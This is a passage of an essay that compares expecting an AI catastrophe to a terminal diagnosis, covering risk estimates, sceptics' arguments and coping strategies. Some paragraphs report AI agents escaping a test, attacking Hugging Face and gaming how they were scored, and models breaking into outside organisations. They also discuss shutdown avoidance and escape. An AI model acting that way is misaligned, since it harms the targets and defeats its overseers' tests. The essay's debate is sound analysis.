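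For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report for the same institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 experts and forecasters because they disagreed about the risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Both groups had time to study the arguments and question each other, so ignorance of the arguments does not explain the gap.

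Some experts refuse to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts on the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60–80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate, so an average of the numbers leaves them out.

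### Estimates by individual researchers

Individual researchers have given much higher figures than the survey medians, especially since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. All the estimates below except the last row come from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and the note *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The last row comes from Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

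| Person | Chance of extinction | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
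| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 99.5% (for one journalist's death) | None given | Kraus |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing. Someone who accepted that figure, but saw a 40% chance of regulation or a slowdown and thought either would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 46%. Yudkowsky's figure was for the journalist Kevin Roose, whom he told to expect to be killed by AI.

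The people who speak publicly are not a random sample either. Irving and Nanda appeared in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

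The warnings became more urgent during the autumn of 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and several other alarmed researchers. The magazine calls the idea of a government overthrow by the following May an outlying view, and says that most people in this small community still think the extreme dangers are more likely to be years than months away.

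Of the people in the table, only Yudkowsky gives a figure that would clearly count as a terminal diagnosis.

### The case against the diagnosis

Sceptics say that people who predict AI catastrophe have misread the evidence, or have none. Kraus, who is more undecided than sceptical, says the case for doom depends on three questions: how hard it is to make very capable AI pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what people will do before such an AI exists.

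Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is extremely hard, partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream. They say that training an AI to be helpful may similarly give it strange goals that show only once it is powerful. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the analogy is wrong. Evolution, they argue, can shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI system directly, so they think it is more like a child's upbringing. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very likely come to think so too.

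Barnett and colleagues' deeper objection is that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's theory wrong. If a chatbot behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a sign of alien motives, but if it behaves well, they say it was merely trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. The biscuits are consistent with the plot, but nobody has a reason to believe in it. They also say that developers made language models far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them.

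Barnett and colleagues wrote this on the website of Mechanize, the company they run, which critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the answer, as do many people who warn about AI. A commenter on their essay made a better objection, that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. That may be true, but then someone who is 99% sure of doom is relying on a theory whose main prediction nobody has been able to check.

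In July 2026, eight months after the essay, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat it. People who fear a takeover can point out that hundreds of systems trained with current methods worked together to do something their developers did not want. But Barnett and colleagues had already named "reward hacking", in which a system games the measure of its success, among the most plausible risks, and nobody found a plan to kill people. The attack makes it harder to argue that current training keeps AI under control, but it is much weaker evidence that AI would want everyone dead.

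Even a hostile AI would have to succeed in causing a catastrophe, for example by making a virus. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it all. If this were easy, he says, designing drugs would be too. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that claims about extinction leave out the details needed to test them. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of powerful AI, answers that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick someone into building the virus for it.

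Larsen's answer makes a terrible pandemic easier to imagine, but extinction requires much more. A virus that killed nine people in ten would leave more than 800 million alive. To kill everyone, the AI would also have to reach people in isolated places or destroy the conditions that survivors need. This is one of the sceptics' strongest points against the terminal comparison, because it casts doubt on the claim that everyone dies even if AI proves very dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence could invent methods no human can foresee. If so, today's obstacles don't guarantee safety, but it is also hard to see how anyone could assign a 99.5% probability to extinction.

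Kraus's last question is about time. Yudkowsky and Soares think people get only one try, because safety methods tested on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. Their example is Microsoft, which a government could not simply switch off but which could not take over the world either. AI at that level would give people a chance to see problems and correct them. Kraus adds that job losses, scams or smaller disasters might alarm the public and lead governments to act, so forecasting doom can help to prevent it.

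The time before any catastrophe depends on how far AI can speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or they may overrate their own work, and the interviews don't show which.

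These arguments make a terminal diagnosis look premature, but they do not show that humanity is safe. Kraus says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. The risk is still worth investigating, just as a doctor would want to test a lump even if they doubted it was cancer.

### Counting patients and estimating something new

Bischoff and colleagues found that 46% of hospital patients with a functional score of 50 died within six months. This figure is a frequency, which anyone with the records could check by counting the patients again. A doctor may be wrong to apply it to a particular patient, but it describes what happened to the patients in the study. Ruby's 90–95% is a credence, or degree of belief. He could not calculate a frequency because there are no past cases of civilisations building superhuman AI.

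*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that actuarial tables work because insurers know how often things have happened before. Human extinction has never happened, so on this view an estimate ought to start from zero. But however dangerous the world had been, people would find no past human extinction, because it would have left nobody to look. One reader of *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* similarly argued that someone born in 1988 could not have seen the world end before then, but that this does not protect them afterwards. The record is also weak evidence about a technology that did not exist for most of it. Since there are no past human extinctions to count, the case for extinction has to rest on an argument about how AI would cause it, and the estimate can be no better than that argument.

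Credences about extinction from AI are also harder to check than a doctor's prognoses. If a doctor gives 1,000 patients a 46% chance of dying within six months and about 460 do, the doctor's forecasts are good on average, whatever happens to each patient. Nobody can score extinction forecasts this way, because extinction would leave nobody to score them. Survival wouldn't prove a 90% forecast wrong either, since that forecast still allowed a 10% chance of survival.

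Forecasters can at least build a record on related questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to give superforecasters less weight on how soon AI will become very capable, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, since people who agree about the speed of progress can disagree about what a very capable AI would do.

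The two kinds of probability are not perfectly distinct. Gould had to judge how far he differed from the patients in the statistics, and a doctor facing a very rare disease may have only a few cases to go on. But doctors find out within months or years whether they were right, and can make a better prognosis for the next patient.

Someone who has to live with the disagreement may want to combine the estimates. Suppose a woman has two friends whose judgement she trusts equally. One gives extinction a 5% chance and the other 90%. A simple average is 47.5%. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, in three steps:

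1. She turns the probabilities into odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, or 9.
2. She multiplies the two odds, which gives about 0.474, and takes the square root, about 0.688.
3. She turns the result back into a probability: 0.688 divided by 1.688 is about 41%.

In this case the methods nearly agree. But if her first friend had said 0.12%, like the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the simple average would still be about 45%, while the second method would give about 9%. The simple average barely changes whether a sceptic says one chance in 20 or one in 800. The result also depends on how much she trusts each friend. If she gave the friend who said 5% three times as much weight as the other, the simple average would be about 26% and the second method would give about 16%.

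Choices that have nothing to do with AI could therefore move her estimate almost anywhere between "probably not" and "a coin toss". Neither of her friends believes the combined figure. If one doctor thought there was a 5% chance that a lump was cancer and another thought 90%, they would take a biopsy rather than tell the patient 41%. Pooling estimates is a reasonable way to decide how to act when no such test exists, but it does not produce a diagnosis.

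### How high is high enough?

One reader of Ruby's guide wrote that someone who puts the chance of doom at 20–30%, or even 50%, can still be positive, but that anything higher sounds like a terminal illness. The reader added that because the number is subjective, it must be wrong to live as if you knew it was right.

The threshold fits how doctors use the word "terminal", since a doctor would still discuss recovery with a patient who had an even chance of surviving. It works less well as a guide to what people can bear, because some people will lie awake over a 10% chance that their children die, while others stay cheerful at 90%.

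People don't wait until a danger passes 50% before acting on it. Nanda calls his own figure of at least 10% "ridiculously high", and most people would refuse to board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. It may begin to make sense to describe AI risk as a terminal illness somewhere above 50%, but there are reasons to act on it at much lower probabilities.

Ruby answered the point about subjectivity with a hypothetical example. If you believe there is a 90% chance that a vial of tasty liquid is poison, you will not drink it. Hearing from people who disagree might change your estimate, but you would still have to act on whatever estimate you ended up with. He is right. People act on subjective probabilities whenever they choose a career or decide whether to trust a stranger, and they could hardly act at all if they relied only on counted frequencies.

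But the example assumes the 90% is right. When Ruby considered whether disagreement should make him less confident, he said he wished he could have that much faith in people. Another reader replied that staying at 90% also requires faith in people, in yourself and those who agree with you. This reader's estimate was lower partly because they did not think the AI safety community's judgement was much better than everyone else's. The reader's argument seems better to me, because if equally informed people examined the vial and most thought it was probably safe, the person who was 90% sure it held poison would need to explain what the others had missed.

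Someone who refuses the vial also gives up almost nothing if the liquid is harmless, but living for years as though death were near can mean giving up a great deal if it does not come.

### A diagnosis that other people reject

A terminal diagnosis usually gives a patient a social role as well as information. The sociologist Talcott Parsons described this "sick role" in his 1951 book *The Social System*. Society excuses sick people from some of their normal duties and does not blame them for being ill. In return, they must want to get better, seek competent help and cooperate with it. Other people usually honour this arrangement because a doctor has confirmed the illness. The diagnosis lets a patient take leave from work and claim benefits, and friends bring food and don't expect an explanation for a cancelled dinner.

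A person who expects to die from AI has no such finding to show. They look healthy, and an employer who asked ten AI researchers to confirm the diagnosis would probably get estimates ranging from under 1% to more than 25%. The person also cannot easily meet Parsons's condition of seeking competent help, because people disagree about who is competent. Patients with chronic fatigue syndrome had a similar problem for many years. Their symptoms were real, but many doctors doubted the illness, so families and employers often did too.

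Their grief can go unrecognised as well. Kenneth Doka, who studies bereavement, introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" in the 1980s for grief over a loss that a person cannot openly acknowledge or publicly mourn, or for which they get no social support. His examples include a secret lover's death and a miscarriage that other people treat as minor. Someone grieving over AI is in a more unusual position, because the loss has not happened and most people around them do not expect it to.

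One commenter on Ruby's guide asked, "Who can I talk to about my doom?" They had tried a married couple they were friends with, but only the husband was willing to talk. The wife refused because she found the subject too stressful. The commenter's parents did not understand AI. The commenter had considered seeing a therapist for the first time, but was afraid that a therapist who knew nothing about the subject would start to worry about it too. A cancer patient's friends may also avoid the topic, but the patient would not expect to frighten an oncologist by discussing it.

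This isolation seems odd given opinion polls. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet most people go to work and use chatbots as before. They may have answered with a distant possibility in mind, without expecting to die of it, which would explain why a neighbour who gave the same answer as Ruby's commenter might be no help.

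People who feel diagnosed can find recognition among others who share the forecast, as they do in the comments below Ruby's essay. But if the only people who take someone's fear seriously also have a high p(doom), that person may lose their support by lowering their own estimate. Conversely, someone surrounded by people who laugh at the subject may play down a worry that the evidence would justify. Neither pressure is a good reason to change an estimate.

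Friends can comfort somebody who is afraid of dying because of AI without first deciding whether that will happen, just as a nurse can treat a patient's panic while the doctors wait for test results.

### What evidence could narrow the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups which events before 2030 would change their minds most. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups. Much of the disagreement was about how the world works over longer periods, which a single test cannot settle. The study predates the attack on Hugging Face, and repeating it with the same people would be useful.

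Better evidence about the speed of AI research would help, because the sceptics' case for gradual correction is weaker if there is less time between a worrying system and an unstoppable one. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is one of the most alarmed people in the debate, said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

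Developers could test predictions about alignment by saying, before they train a new system, which kinds of misbehaviour they expect, and then publishing the results whether or not they were right. If systems became more capable for several generations and stayed within their limits, even when they had a chance to escape unnoticed, people with a high p(doom) would have good reason to lower it. If each generation found ways around controls that had held for the one before, sceptics would have reason to raise theirs. Laboratory trials could also show how much AI helps people with the physical steps that Xing describes.

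*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out expectations shared by some people who think AI may transform the world within a decade and some who think it will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. According to a summary of the article, both sides agreed that AI would behave mostly like a normal technology before the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad range of human abilities. They also expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If it became dependable at such work much earlier, both sides would have underestimated its abilities.

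The two sides would still disagree about what comes afterwards. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts rapid change, disputes the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can control advanced AI well enough without first aligning it. Evidence on the first claim is already arriving. The second is harder to test safely because a decisive test would require systems that might be able to escape.

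## Whether action can still change the outcome

Many people reject the comparison with a terminal diagnosis because people would have to cause an AI catastrophe and could choose to stop. A tumour grows whatever anyone decides, but an AI system able to kill everyone would exist only if investors paid for it, engineers trained it, manufacturers supplied the chips and governments allowed it. Someone can hold this view and still agree with Ruby that the odds are terrible. They only reject the other assumption normally behind a terminal diagnosis, that nobody can change the outcome.

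Yudkowsky gave the main reply in 2022, writing that even if Google's DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, a competitor would destroy the world about a year later. Each company can stop only itself, so the outcome depends heavily on whether enough of them would stop together.

### What a patient's effort can do

The evidence that a determined attitude helps cancer patients live longer is poor, though they often hear that they must fight. The idea that it helps comes largely from an early study of 57 patients, in which those with a high "fighting spirit" were more likely to survive for 5 to 10 years without disease. According to *Fighting spirit expressed by women with breast cancer*, a larger study of 578 patients did not find the same benefit, and neither did a later one.

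Petticrew, Bell and Hunter reviewed 26 studies of survival and 11 of recurrence in *Influence of psychological coping on survival and recurrence in people with cancer* (2002). Ten studies examined fighting spirit and 12 examined helplessness or hopelessness, and most found no significant link with survival or recurrence. The significant results came from a few small studies, according to the University of Glasgow's *Psychological coping styles and cancer survival*, and there was no good evidence that acceptance, fatalism or denial mattered much.

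Some studies do link patients' attitudes to their outcomes. Of the five breast cancer studies of fighting spirit listed in *The effect of psychosocial factors on breast cancer outcome*, one linked it to longer survival, one to fewer recurrences and three to neither. *Mental adjustment to cancer and its relation to anxiety, depression, HRQL* reports a slightly higher risk of death among laryngeal cancer patients who felt helpless. Getting worse can make patients feel helpless, which could explain part of such a link, although tumour stage did not predict how patients in that study responded.

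Petticrew told The Independent that patients had felt moral pressure to react in a certain way, and that nobody should feel obliged to. *Biopsychosocial Correlates of Adjustment to Cancer during Chemotherapy*, which is more favourable to fighting spirit, also warns that such pressure can leave patients feeling guilty or inadequate.

Patients can still do things that help. Taking the drug tamoxifen for five years cuts deaths from hormone-sensitive breast cancer by about a third, and a woman's attitude affects that benefit only if it leads her to stop taking the drug. Similarly, a frame of mind makes people safer from AI only if it leads someone to do something that lowers the risk. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about which frame of mind does that.

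### Dying with dignity, or playing to your outs

In his "death with dignity" post of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He argued that people lose the will to work when even doubling the chance of survival would leave it almost zero. He proposed that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, a goal they could reach. Because of the date, some readers hoped the post was a joke, but he had been saying much the same in private and in public since the previous year.

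*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes three ways to stay motivated when humanity's odds of survival are low. People can change their psychology, which is hard. They can change their beliefs and hope for better odds than the evidence supports. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky suggested, from "humanity survives" to "my actions make survival more likely". The original goal is all or nothing, but a person can make progress on the new one every day.

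Yudkowsky measured dignity by the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 1% chance of survival (odds of 1 to 99) to a 2% chance (1 to 49) multiplies the odds by about 2.02, which adds just over one bit. Ten bits would raise a chance of one in a thousand to about an even chance. In principle, enough dignity would mean that nobody dies, though Yudkowsky told readers not to get their hopes up.

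A bit is worth very different amounts depending on where humanity starts.

| Chance of survival | After gaining one bit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

With eight billion people alive, one bit of dignity saves about 8 million lives on average if the chance of survival is 0.1%, and about 1.3 billion if it is 50%. One reader of the post objected that dignity is therefore a poor guide for anyone unsure of the odds, because a bit counts the same in both cases. The reader argued that such a person should favour work that would help if the situation is less desperate than it looks, since a bit saves far more lives there. Yudkowsky's own behaviour fits the objection. He says he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was about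 50%.

Yudkowsky still wanted people to keep trying, since giving up would lower the odds of survival. The post was largely a warning against wishful thinking. Some people reason that everyone will die if their plan can't work, so they may as well assume it will. Yudkowsky replied that people who make one such assumption usually make more. Someone who makes three, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of being real. He thought people who had kept working from realistic assumptions were the most likely to benefit from a stroke of luck.

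In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts this strategy but wants a different name for it. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. Oregon's assisted dying law is called the Death with Dignity Act. The phrase made him think of a patient who is peaceful and no longer fighting to survive, which is the attitude Yudkowsky was trying to discourage.

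Ladish borrowed his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. When a player is far behind, limiting the damage usually just delays the loss. A good player works out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and plays as though one of them will come, staying alert while knowing that defeat is likely. Nobody has a list of outs for AI, and Ladish says playing to them may mean spending most of the time looking for some, such as a promising line of research, a very talented researcher or a policy that would slow the race between companies.

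In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby worries that Ladish's frame makes it easier to slip into fantasy. A *Magic* player who reviewed his essay pointed out that playing to your outs might mean relying on a 10% event and then an independent 30% event, for a 3% chance of winning. Ruby thinks people can rarely make such complete plans in AI, and that they do better to make modest improvements that would help under many plans, such as ways to see what happens inside AI systems. Ladish seems to allow this, since he says people can work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail.

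Alex Turner, a safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected more strongly. He pictured his mother locked in a vault with his father, his brother and the rest of the planet, and said that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for "plans which get my mother out". Ruby replied that the two searches differ only for someone who is bad at making dignified plans, and thought Turner's defiance looked a little like denial. Ruby is right by Yudkowsky's definition, because a plan is dignified only if it raises the odds of survival. But Turner has noticed a real danger, which is that people who set themselves a score to improve may come to care about the score itself. A researcher can then feel dignified after a year of work that never had any chance of helping.

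People who reply to these posts like to describe computer games they won from seemingly hopeless positions. One player had lost every resource and could build only boxes of dirt, but won by throwing them at an opponent who had become careless. Such stories show that players sometimes give up too early. They are poor evidence about the odds, because people rarely write about games they fought to the end and lost. Games also differ from an AI catastrophe in that a player who loses can start again.

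### One person's share

Suppose 10,000 people work to prevent an AI catastrophe, and together they reduce the chance of it by one percentage point. On average, each of them reduces it by one in a million.

Working to prevent an AI catastrophe adds almost nothing to the life expectancy of the person who does it. If the work raises everyone's chance of survival by one in a million, someone with 40 years left to live gains about 21 minutes on average. Across eight billion people, the same increase saves 8,000 lives on average.

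A patient, by contrast, gets most of the benefit of her own treatment. If chemotherapy raises her chance of survival from 60% to 70%, she gains a tenth of a life on average, and people outside her family gain little. She also has to have the treatment herself, whereas a person who fears AI could leave the work to the other 9,999 people and lose 21 minutes of life on average. This gives selfish people a good reason to do nothing, even if they are certain that the work as a whole will succeed.

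The figure of 8,000 depends entirely on the one percentage point, which is made up for the example. If the real effect were a hundred times smaller, each person's share would be 80 lives, still more than most doctors could hope to save in a year. But nobody can measure effects this small, and almost any project looks worthwhile if someone multiplies a guess by eight billion. The figure is also an average, so some people would achieve nothing and others would make matters worse.

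Duleba's *For every ailment under the sun* is less hopeful about what one person can do. Duleba, a former therapist who works at MIRI, gave the speech for Secular Solstice, a winter celebration for mostly nonreligious people. The title comes from a nursery rhyme about looking for a remedy if there is one and not worrying if there is none. She asked her listeners to sort their problems into those they can control and those they cannot, and said that existential risk probably falls mostly into the second group. She said that people who refuse to admit this become rigid and anxious, angry at everyone, or deeply depressed.

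Duleba said that people who can work productively on AI should do so, and that everybody else may put their effort into improving some other part of the world. Her view fits the one-in-a-million effect a person has on their own survival, and it can comfort people who lie awake feeling that everything depends on them. But it works only as advice to individuals. If all 10,000 people in the example decided that the problem was beyond their control and stopped working on it, the percentage point they together add to the chance of survival would be lost.

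### Forecasts that change what they predict

A version of this problem occurs in hospitals when doctors try to predict whether a patient who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest or brain bleed will recover. If the prognosis is very poor, the family and doctors may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient nearly always dies. The forecast then appears correct, even if the patient would have woken up a week later. The death also enters the records doctors use to make later forecasts, which may then be too pessimistic.

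In a 2001 paper in *Neurology*, *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, Becker and colleagues concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of whether patients with a bleed in the brain survived. In a 2016 study in *Resuscitation*, Elmer and colleagues looked at cardiac arrest patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support within 72 hours because they expected a poor recovery. By comparing them with similar patients who had stayed on support, they estimated that 26% would otherwise have lived to leave hospital and 16% would have recovered well. Guidelines now recommend that doctors wait at least 72 hours before making most such predictions.

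A forecast of AI catastrophe could come true in a similar way if it persuaded people to give up, or to build the technology themselves. Someone who believes powerful AI is inevitable may decide it would be safer in their own hands and start another company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building very capable AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is true, Yudkowsky's warnings about the danger helped bring it closer.

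A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who looked only at the outcome might think the chemists had exaggerated.

A forecast can change the course of a cancer only by influencing what the doctors, family and patient decide to do. With AI, almost everything depends on such decisions. Forecasters still shouldn't lower an honest estimate because it might discourage people, just as a doctor shouldn't misread a scan to keep up a family's spirits. But "we will die unless governments act" is a different forecast from "we will die", because only the first implies that people can do something about it.

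### How people with HIV helped to change their prognosis

Some patients have helped change a terminal diagnosis. In the mid-1980s, doctors expected nearly everyone with AIDS to die within a few years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, in March 1987. The same month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. Many of its members had HIV and had been told to put their affairs in order.

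In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month, the agency announced rules to speed up the approval of treatments for life-threatening illnesses. Other activists taught themselves virology and clinical trial design. Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996) describes how they won enough respect from researchers to take seats on the committees that planned government trials. They also helped persuade officials to give new drugs to people who were too ill to join a trial or lived too far away.

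For several years this did little to keep people alive. In 1993, a large European trial found that starting AZT early gave no lasting benefit. The next year, the Treatment Action Group, which had broken away from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. It argued that faster approval could leave patients without knowing what worked. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 and two more protease inhibitors the following March, and doctors found that combinations of drugs could suppress the virus for years. Between 1996 and 1997, the US death rate from HIV fell by 47%.

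Scientists at drug companies and universities made the treatments, and nobody can say how many months the activists saved. Many of the activists died before 1996, but they changed how researchers tested drugs and how soon patients could get them. Some, such as Peter Staley, lived long enough to take the new drug combinations. The outcome of a terminal diagnosis is therefore not always fixed. Thousands of patients acting together with scientists and officials may be able to change it, even if one patient acting alone cannot.

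ACT UP asked drug makers to speed up products they wanted to sell. AI campaigners have a harder task in this respect, because they are asking companies to hold back products that could make them a fortune. AIDS researchers could also learn from failed trials, but if Yudkowsky is right, humanity will not get a second attempt. But companies already know how to stop training an AI system, whereas ending the AIDS deaths required discovering new drugs.

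### What collective action on AI achieved in 2026

Until 2026, campaigners had collected many signatures but achieved few results. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Companies also kept developing AI after the institute published a shorter statement in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

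By then MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had changed its approach. It had spent most of its existence on technical research, but in a 2024 strategy update it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority. It had lost hope of finding a technical solution and was now relying on persuading people to stop AI development.

In 2026 companies paused some work, mainly because their own systems had broken out of tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause training its most capable models until it was confident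 in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

These pauses show that companies can stop, which sceptics of the 2023 letter had doubted, but not that a company will stay stopped while its competitors advance. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to coordinate on speed and let outside evaluators work inside them. Altman agreed, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had delayed one of his company's models over safety concerns, but implied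 that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Governments did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for the companies to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. Four days earlier, the US had announced a channel for it and China to report AI incidents to each other, and a regular dialogue whose next round was due by November. These talks may make an agreement possible later, but neither government promised to slow AI development.

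Outside evaluators have since produced some evidence that companies would probably not have published unprompted, such as METR's November report on Anthropic.

It is hard to say how much credit campaigners deserve for any of this. The attack on Hugging Face probably changed more minds in a month than the open letters did in three years. But when executives and officials suddenly wanted to act, proposals for outside auditors and evaluators were ready because people had spent years arguing for them. Yudkowsky had hoped for something like this when he wrote that people should be ready for luck they could not predict.

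### Whether talk of doom makes people act

One of the most popular replies to Yudkowsky's post said that helping humanity die with dignity amounted, emotionally, to giving up. But another reader said the post had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they realised that the experts had no plan.

Experiments on other dangers suggest that fear usually makes people somewhat more willing to act. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles, mostly about health, covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a small to moderate positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they told people they were able to take the recommended action, and when that action was needed only once, such as having a test, rather than repeatedly.

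Climate research is closer to the case of AI because, in both, one person's effort makes little difference to the outcome. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information made people about 12 percentage points more willing to share climate information on social media. No message made them do more of a tedious online task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found that reading good news about progress in cutting emissions weakened people's motivation to cut them further.

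*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines about extinction made readers more concerned about catastrophic risk without making them less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured concern, but people can become concerned without writing to a politician or changing jobs.

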